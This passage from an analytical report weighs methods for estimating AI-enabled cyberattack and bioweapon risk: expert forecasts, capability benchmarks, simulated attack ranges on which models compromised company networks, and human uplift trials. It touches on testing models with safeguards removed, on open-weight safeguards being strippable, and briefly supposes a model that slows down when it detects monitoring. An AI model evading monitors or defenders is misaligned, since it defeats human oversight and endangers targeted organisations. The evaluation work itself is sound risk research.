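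Halstead and Righetti describe the wider evidence as mixed. Decomposition has improved accuracy in some cases, but simple models generally forecast as well as complicated ones or better, especially when data are sparse. Errors in many factors can also be in the same direction, and multiplying the factors then compounds them. These problems support using a model with fewer factors as much as they support asking experts for the total risk.

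SaferAI also argues that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but this argument is weaker. Suppose two experts agree on the chance of getting into a firm's network and the chance of encrypting its files, but one expects total losses of $100 million a year and the other expects $10 billion. They must disagree about something else, perhaps how many criminals would join in or how governments would respond. If the organisers build one answer to that question into their model, its output can look more certain than the experts are.

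SaferAI replies that the two experts may be picturing different situations. One might assume today's defences, while the other imagines firms that have done nothing to prepare. A narrow question gives every expert the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the number. These differences may be useful, however, because averaging the answers also averages over assumptions that nobody knows to be right. SaferAI admits that it has no good answer to this argument and has not tested it.

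SaferAI makes a stronger argument when it says that a decomposed model shows where the risk comes from. A total risk estimate of $100 million a year doesn't help a developer choose between blocking one kind of request and monitoring another.

Supporters of direct estimates want experts to explain their totals, with calculations where these help, and they welcome better data on narrow questions. They disagree with SaferAI mainly about how to reach the final figure. SaferAI takes it from the formula, while they would treat the formula's result as one piece of evidence that experts can overrule.

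### Direct forecasts of biological risk

The main direct forecast of biological risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts included heads of leading laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology (FRI, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

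Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any condition and then under various assumptions about AI. These are the experts' median answers:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
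| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against jailbreaking for models with private weights, and a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the added risk.

The second row is higher than the third, although doing well on a written test should be weaker evidence of danger than enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that some respondents were reacting to the general idea of much better AI rather than working out what each condition would change.

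They were also badly wrong about timing. Most respondents expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

This makes the 0.3% hard to interpret. It was a forecast of the actual risk in 2028, so it already included whatever AI progress the experts expected. Someone who held both median views could give the 1.5% scenario at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. On learning that the scenario had come true, they should have raised their forecast to about 1.5%.

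A later FRI survey gives little sign of such a move. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different from those in the earlier survey, and they may have thought that newer safeguards were containing the risk. Even so, experts' forecasts of the risk if AI reached some level appear to be a poor guide to what experts believe once it has.

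Parry and colleagues could also score some forecasts, because they asked respondents to predict a controlled trial of novices doing laboratory work. The figures are the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
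| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents in the first study expected AI to take longer to pass a demanding test than it did, while these respondents overestimated how much AI would help people with lab work. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. If the pattern holds, knowing a field well is not enough to estimate its total risk accurately.

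Medians also don't show how widely forecasts vary. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After 65 of the respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed noticeably. Evidence and discussion may therefore help with broad questions as well as narrow ones, though closer agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

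A decomposed model of a related risk gives similar results. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies separate estimates for factors such as the number of capable people, their intent and their chance of success. He estimates that AI that coaches people through both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates from his 11 reviewers rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures cover only attacks by individuals or very small groups, so they should be lower than FRI's, but the sixfold or sevenfold increase is not far from FRI's fourfold or fivefold one. Righetti also worked on the 2025 FRI study, and the two projects draw on similar evidence, so their agreement is weak confirmation of either.

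### The closest cyber equivalents

Halstead and Righetti's study of worms is the closest counterpart in cyber, and it is more useful for this dispute because it uses both methods. It covers worms that encrypt or destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively in 2017. Both worms relied on "elite exploits", their term for exploits that work on very widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and spread without any action by the user. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits used in both, and attackers used them within two months of a public leak.

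In 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered questions for a study that Halstead and Righetti ran with FRI. The study compares a scenario without further AI progress with one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. In the second scenario, anyone can download the AI, and it has no safeguards.

The decomposed version is much shorter than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, it multiplies the chance that the class can launch such a worm by the chance that someone in it would want to. The chance of at least one attack is then

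1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

where each p is the result for one class. If only two classes posed a threat, with chances of 10% and 20%, the combined chance would be 28%. Multiplying by damage of $10 billion would give $2.8 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti stop at the first major attack, because it might prompt better defences or inspire imitators. That avoids part of the problem with static models, at the price of leaving later attacks out.

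With the respondents' estimates, this model puts the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The same survey also asked for totals directly:

| Median answer for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
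| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The direct totals imply added damage of $52 billion and $23 billion. Later attacks could explain part of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti find even the totals without further AI progress implausible. Major worms of this kind caused damage on the order of $1 billion a year between 2009 and 2025, and the largest attacks should account for most of the harm. If a first attack of $10 billion or more causes between $10 billion and $100 billion in damage, the experts' 12% estimate implies about $2.4 billion a year from such an attack. The same group's answers to two direct questions therefore imply baseline figures that differ by a factor of about six.

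Very small probabilities may explain some of this. To calculate expected damage, Halstead and Righetti asked for the chance that yearly losses would fall in each of several ranges. The median answer for losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion was about 0.1%. That answer alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, yet few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one. A direct estimate can include tail risk, which SaferAI's models may miss, but the result depends heavily on probabilities that experts have little basis for choosing.

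The study's own estimates of the total risk were broadly similar to those of the median expert and the median superforecaster, but the three differed on who would cause it. So agreement on the total can hide disagreement about the parts, as well as the reverse. This matters for policy. Respondents thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers and that sophisticated groups could get around them, so two people with the same total could reasonably disagree about whether safeguards would do much good.

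These medians are all uncertain because so few experts responded. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts, and gave them no chance to discuss their answers. Timing was a problem here too. The respondents expected AI to reach the specified level around 2030, but by mid-2026 Halstead and Righetti thought it hard to rule out that Claude Mythos would meet it if Anthropic published the model without safeguards.

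Another direct forecast covers ordinary cybercrime. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts forecast in May and June 2026 how much victims would report losing to the FBI. The median answers depend on how quickly AI advances by 2030:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

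Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that pace, they would double twice more to about $84 billion in 2031, so the median expert expects growth to slow even if AI advances rapidly. But the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in that case.

The 52% gap between the two forecasts for 2031 doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense, because AI is already a capable assistant in the slow scenario. Some of the gap may not be caused by AI. The forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion depending on how far AI gets by 2030, although progress in 2029 can't affect crime in 2026. The respondents presumably thought that a world on course for rapid progress would already look different in 2026. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

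### Scoring both methods on the same outcomes

The dispute is partly empirical, and an experiment could help resolve it. Organisers would randomly divide cybersecurity experts into groups and give them all the same information about current AI. One group would estimate next year's total losses from, say, ransomware. Another would answer narrower questions, and a model fixed in advance would combine their answers into a total. A third group could see the model's result before estimating the total, which is close to what critics of SaferAI's approach recommend. SaferAI would like to check its models against direct estimates, but so far it has lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts.

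Scoring should reward ranges that are narrow and contain the truth. One standard rule for a 90% range adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If losses turn out to be $40 billion, a range of $30 billion to $50 billion scores 20, which is its width in billions. A range of $33 billion to $38 billion scores 45, which is 5 for its width plus 40 for missing by $2 billion.

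The forecasts would have to be about cybercrime as it actually happens, since nobody will observe a year of it without AI. SaferAI would so need to estimate how many attackers use AI, instead of assuming that all of them do. Separate forecasts for different crimes and countries could produce dozens of results within a year or two, if the loss records are good enough to score the forecasts against.

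Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check against outcomes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether a state-linked attack that made substantial use of AI would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The crowd gave it a 4% chance, and it did not happen. That outcome would be almost as likely if the true chance were 10% as if it were 1%. We would need about 190 years without the kind of epidemic FRI asked about before the evidence favoured a yearly risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one.

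A partial solution is to score people on related questions that resolve sooner and give more weight to those who do well. Parry and colleagues did this with the laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate forecasters had put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group, and they lowered it to 0.10% after seeing the results. Whether skill at predicting a laboratory trial carries over to predicting epidemics is a guess. In cyber, the gap between forecasting ordinary fraud and forecasting a worm that causes $10 billion in damage may be just as large.

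## Do test scores predict success against defended networks?

Capability thresholds and SaferAI's risk models both rely on the assumption that a model's test performance is good evidence of what it could do in a real attack. Real attackers have to find a way in, avoid notice and cope with defenders who change the network during the attack. Many tests leave these steps out, so a high score can overstate the danger. Scores can also understate the danger, because evaluators often give a model less computing time than a serious attacker would pay for.

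### Two benchmarks and their ceiling

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. A model gets a description, some files and a command line. The benchmark rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, no model in 2024 solved a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the easier tasks succeeded. Human solve time therefore looked like a sensible scale for AI ability.

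A puzzle of this kind has a known solution, though, and wrong guesses usually cost nothing. Several of the same researchers then moved closer to real software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw appears in three tasks:

| Task | What the model knows about the flaw | Best score at launch, May 2025 |
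|---|---|---|
| Detect: find a flaw and show that it works | Nothing | 12.5% |
| Exploit: attack a given flaw | Its details | 67.5% |
| Patch: repair it without breaking the system | Its details | 90% |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much a hint about the flaw helps. Criminals who use publicly known flaws already have that hint, so Exploit is a fair test of what a model could do for them. Detect is closer to the search for zero-days. SaferAI credited o3 with five tasks, which matches o3's 12.5% score on Detect, so the risk models appear to use this harder version. The Patch scores show that the same models can also help defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

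SaferAI's "saturated" level was hypothetical in 2025. Leading models have now more or less reached it on Cybench, scoring about 93% according to Anterola and colleagues, and on other capture-the-flag sets. OpenAI's scores on its own challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, and the company retired the challenges within a year. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, solved each of a set of RAND's challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

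BountyBench is less clear, because its launch scores are too old to describe current models. A model such as Astra, which has found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, would presumably score much higher than 12.5% on Detect, but how close it would come to 100% is unknown.

Saturation makes SaferAI's models much less useful for comparing new AI systems. The curve that links benchmark levels to the expert estimates ends at "saturated", so GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would probably both be at or near that point and get about the same expected loss, although Astra can complete a simulated attack that Sol has never completed. The last point is also vague, because "can solve everything" describes both a system that only just manages the hardest task and one far beyond it, and the experts may have pictured either. Harder indicators would distinguish between AI systems again, but SaferAI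 would need new expert estimates to go with them.

### How long a task a model can finish

A percentage score gives no idea how hard the solved tasks were. A time horizon expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR, which developed the method for software tasks, fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

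chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Suppose h is 4 hours and k is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task, so its 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour. With k = 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

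Analysts then fit a second curve through the horizons of the best models at each date:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ d)

where d is the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this with its own self-contained cyber tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and uses experts' guesses for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example, with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when it may use 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each task.

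Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's main results. The last column below gives each doubling time as growth per year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
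| AISI, February 2026, for progress since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI and Lyptus agree fairly well on the recent pace, but a one-month difference in doubling time compounds. Over two years, the horizon grows 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months and 18-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. These fits use few models, and when AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

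The token budget matters more than any of this. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the recent doubling time in that study, it would take about ten months of model progress to produce the same gain. AISI keeps its token cap low so that it can compare old and new models, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed low cap probably also understates how fast models are improving.

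By spring 2026, AISI was running out of tasks long enough for this method. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted it. When a model almost never fails, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate drops, so the fitted horizon depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Both models beat the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

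### Rehearsing a whole attack

Someone who can solve each puzzle separately may still fail to combine them into a full attack, so cyber ranges test whether they can. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

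Progress on long chains of steps can look sudden. If all 32 steps had to succeed on the first try, a model with a 93% chance of completing each step would finish about 10% of its runs, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60%. In practice a model can retry a failed step, but a modest improvement in reliability can still turn occasional success into the usual result.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
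|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a second range | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Anterola and colleagues report two successes for GPT-5.5, not three. By July 2026 the best-performing model completed The Last Ones in seven of ten runs. But the network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it.

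AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete way through, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models had to gain administrator control of a fictional company's research systems, starting with no login details and no guidance beyond the goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. This is close to one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

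Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed on the range. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this range is above about 74%.

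GPT-5.6 Sol nearly mastered a weakly defended network, The Last Ones, but never succeeded on a better-secured one, Zero Energy. Its result on The Last Ones was the best in AISI's summer comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Test scores can still rank models correctly, and Astra also scored well ahead of Sol in Irregular's tests. But they are much worse at predicting when a model will start to succeed against a harder target, and AISI's own forecast for Zero Energy was wrong.

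The result favours the models because a mistake in a router's settings let them reach protected internal services from their starting machine and skip part of the attack. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test one starting position outside the network and one inside. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and it disabled the models' own safeguards.

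### When defenders respond

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team to investigate alarms or cut off the intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

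A simple calculation shows how much a security team could change. Suppose that in every hour of an attack the team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and throwing it out:

| Length of the attack | Chance of finishing before the team intervenes |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 76% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 45% |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 11% |

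Both models have a perfect record on the range, but in this example the newer one succeeds about four times as often at its median speed. The 5% figure is invented, and working faster may set off more alarms, or a model that detects monitoring may slow down. Still, speed and stealth can matter a great deal on a defended network without affecting the score on an undefended one. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time.

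There is some evidence that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. On Irregular's individual tasks, Astra averaged 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An average across all three would show a clear improvement, even though evasion, the skill that a security team tests most directly, barely changed.

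Irregular also has FrontierCyber, a suite of real systems that includes phones, databases and live networks with their normal defences switched on. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular plants no flaws in them and leaves tripwires, such as uniquely named apps, to detect partial success. This is more realistic than a puzzle, but nobody knows in advance how hard each target is, so Irregular has to estimate the difficulty and revise its estimate afterwards. Irregular found that Astra could exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, yet Astra solved it every time, so "hardened" evidently covers very different levels of security, which is a problem for a threshold that relies on the term.

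Contests with live opponents are rarer. In one competition for college students, Anthropic entered a defence team of up to 32 AI agents alongside ten student teams of eight. The agents finished seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The ranking is only a rough comparison because the agents faced two attackers who used closely supervised AI agents, while the students faced other attackers. The result suggests that AI defenders with little human help were not yet good enough in spring 2026 to fully counter AI-assisted attackers, but it doesn't show how well a model attacks when professionals are defending.

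There is also little evidence comparing AI with working professionals. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but fell far behind on the final multi-step ones. The results are the company's own, reported in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), and the contest predates every model in the range results above. AISI later spent two weeks using leading models to search a staging copy of its own defended cloud platform for weaknesses. The models helped staff find several real problems, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an intruder impersonate other users. The models can clearly find weaknesses in production-style systems, but AISI's staff were working with them and had no reason to stop them.

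A better test would give a model and a professional testing team the same live company network, with its security staff on duty and unaware of the timing, and record how far each got before the staff expelled it. Sperisen and colleagues also argue for tests with active defenders, but note that these are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Such tests would directly improve SaferAI's risk models, because the attacker's chance of success in those models is supposed to be the chance against a real, defended firm.

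### The lag of open-weight models

AISI and Irregular usually test models with safeguards off because they want to measure a model's full ability. The results therefore overstate what a member of the public could get from a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. Testing without safeguards is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can often remove the safeguards.

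AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on separate cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the separate tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than a model seven months older. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus puts the lag at 5.7 months.

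A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where the best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A single figure for the lag therefore hides large differences between skills.

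Open models can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, which is quite possible for a model that stalls early.

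Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open developers will reproduce the large jumps of 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched the April models by July. The lag matters for a risk estimate because it roughly limits how long a developer's access controls can keep a given ability from criminals.

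### Why biology has no such rehearsal

Nobody can ethically run the biological equivalent of Zero Energy, so every biological test is a proxy for part of the process.

This changes what a pass and a fail are worth. Suppose an evaluator starts out 30% confident that a model has the dangerous ability in question, which in cyber means carrying out a complete attack on a defended network. Bayes' rule gives the confidence after each result, using invented pass rates:

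| Test | Pass rate if the model has the ability | Pass rate if it does not | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: written exam | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Cyber: range without defenders | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Cyber: range with realistic defenders | 60% | 1% | 96% | 15% |

Passing the exam is very weak evidence that a model could take a novice through the whole process, because many models that couldn't would pass it too. Completing a realistic attack is nearly conclusive evidence. The middle row shows why the lack of defenders matters so much. Without them, a rehearsal is still partly a proxy, though a much better one than an exam. Testers in cyber could fix this with money and effort, but the obstacle in biology is ethical and would remain however much they spent.

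This difference affects the burden of proof when a developer claims that a model is below a threshold. In cyber, an outside evaluator can refute the claim with a successful run if the range fairly represents the target that the threshold describes. A developer that hasn't run the obvious test has little defence. A failed run supports the claim less strongly than a successful run refutes it, because the model might succeed with a bigger budget or better tools, but others can repeat the test with both.

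In biology, no acceptable experiment could show directly that a developer is wrong to say its model falls below a threshold. Nobody will demonstrate a weapon whether or not the model is dangerous, so the lack of a demonstration isn't evidence that the model is safe. If a threshold counts as crossed only after someone proves it, a biological threshold about a finished weapon may never take effect. Requiring the developer to rule the ability out avoids this problem, but the requirement becomes harder to satisfy with every proxy test that models pass, and it will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that didn't need them. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that risk in 2025 for their lower biological thresholds. Anthropic's later judgement that a model fell short of CB-2 put more weight on what the model still seemed unable to do.

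A claim of that kind needs more support than the corresponding claim about cyber. The developer should identify the step at which the model fails, show that it still fails there with strong prompting and tools, and explain why a person couldn't easily get help with that step elsewhere. The developer should also state before testing which result would change its conclusion. OpenAI has tried to do this by setting numerical levels for predicting laboratory experiments.

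## How much do people gain from AI in controlled trials?

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who would use it. That person may ask the wrong questions, distrust a correct answer or fail at something the model can't do for them, such as keeping cells alive in a dish. Human uplift trials involve real users, so the results reflect these difficulties. In the better trials, researchers decide at random who gets AI, because otherwise the AI users might be more skilled or determined than the other participants.

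### How the design shapes the result

Researchers can describe the same result in several ways, and the choice makes a big difference to how large it sounds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without AI. Both invented trials below have an odds ratio of 4:

| Invented trial | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio of success rates |
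|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.5 |
| Easier task | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 |

A ratio of success rates also has an upper limit. If the control group scores 25%, no AI can produce a fivefold gain, because that would take a score of 125%.

The control group can usually use the internet, but search engines now show AI answers, which researchers have to block. A short trial favours AI if the main benefit is speed, since the control group might have finished with another week. But it can hide a benefit if people need weeks to learn to use a model well.

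How much people gain from AI probably depends most on the setting. In written exercises, participants write a plan that nobody carries out, and experts judge whether it would work. In computer tasks, researchers can check the answer. In a laboratory, participants also need manual skill and have to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Early biological trials

The trials of 2024 and 2025 were mostly small, and most were paper exercises. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare the trials' designs in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one trial that was not a paper exercise, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never worked in a laboratory had to put a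 piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a small protein.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks on biological threats | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | Plan the acquisition of a weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
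| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 people | Basic genetic work in a laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to tell |

RAND's p-value means that, if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. But with 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a huge effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's ratios are more striking, but each condition had so few people that one unusually good or bad participant could shift them noticeably.

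### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect than RAND or OpenAI had. Novices answered questions and did programming tasks from eight benchmarks, including the four SecureBio tests described earlier. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

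Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Average accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, compared with an average of 22% for expert virologists.

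Only ten people took the written part of the study, so however many questions they answered, the results are better evidence about these tests than about how much novices vary. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which would mean that much of AI's value on other tasks came from finding the right information. That explanation is tentative, because the models refused some requests on this task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

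The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On SecureBio's test of molecular biology methods, AI alone scored 49%, novices with AI 25% and experts 33%. An untrained person can't easily tell which of two conflicting answers is right, and may replace a correct answer with a worse one. The model's score alone would therefore have overstated what these users could do with it, even though the test involved no lab work.

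### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose result most forecasters had overestimated. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

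The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

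The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

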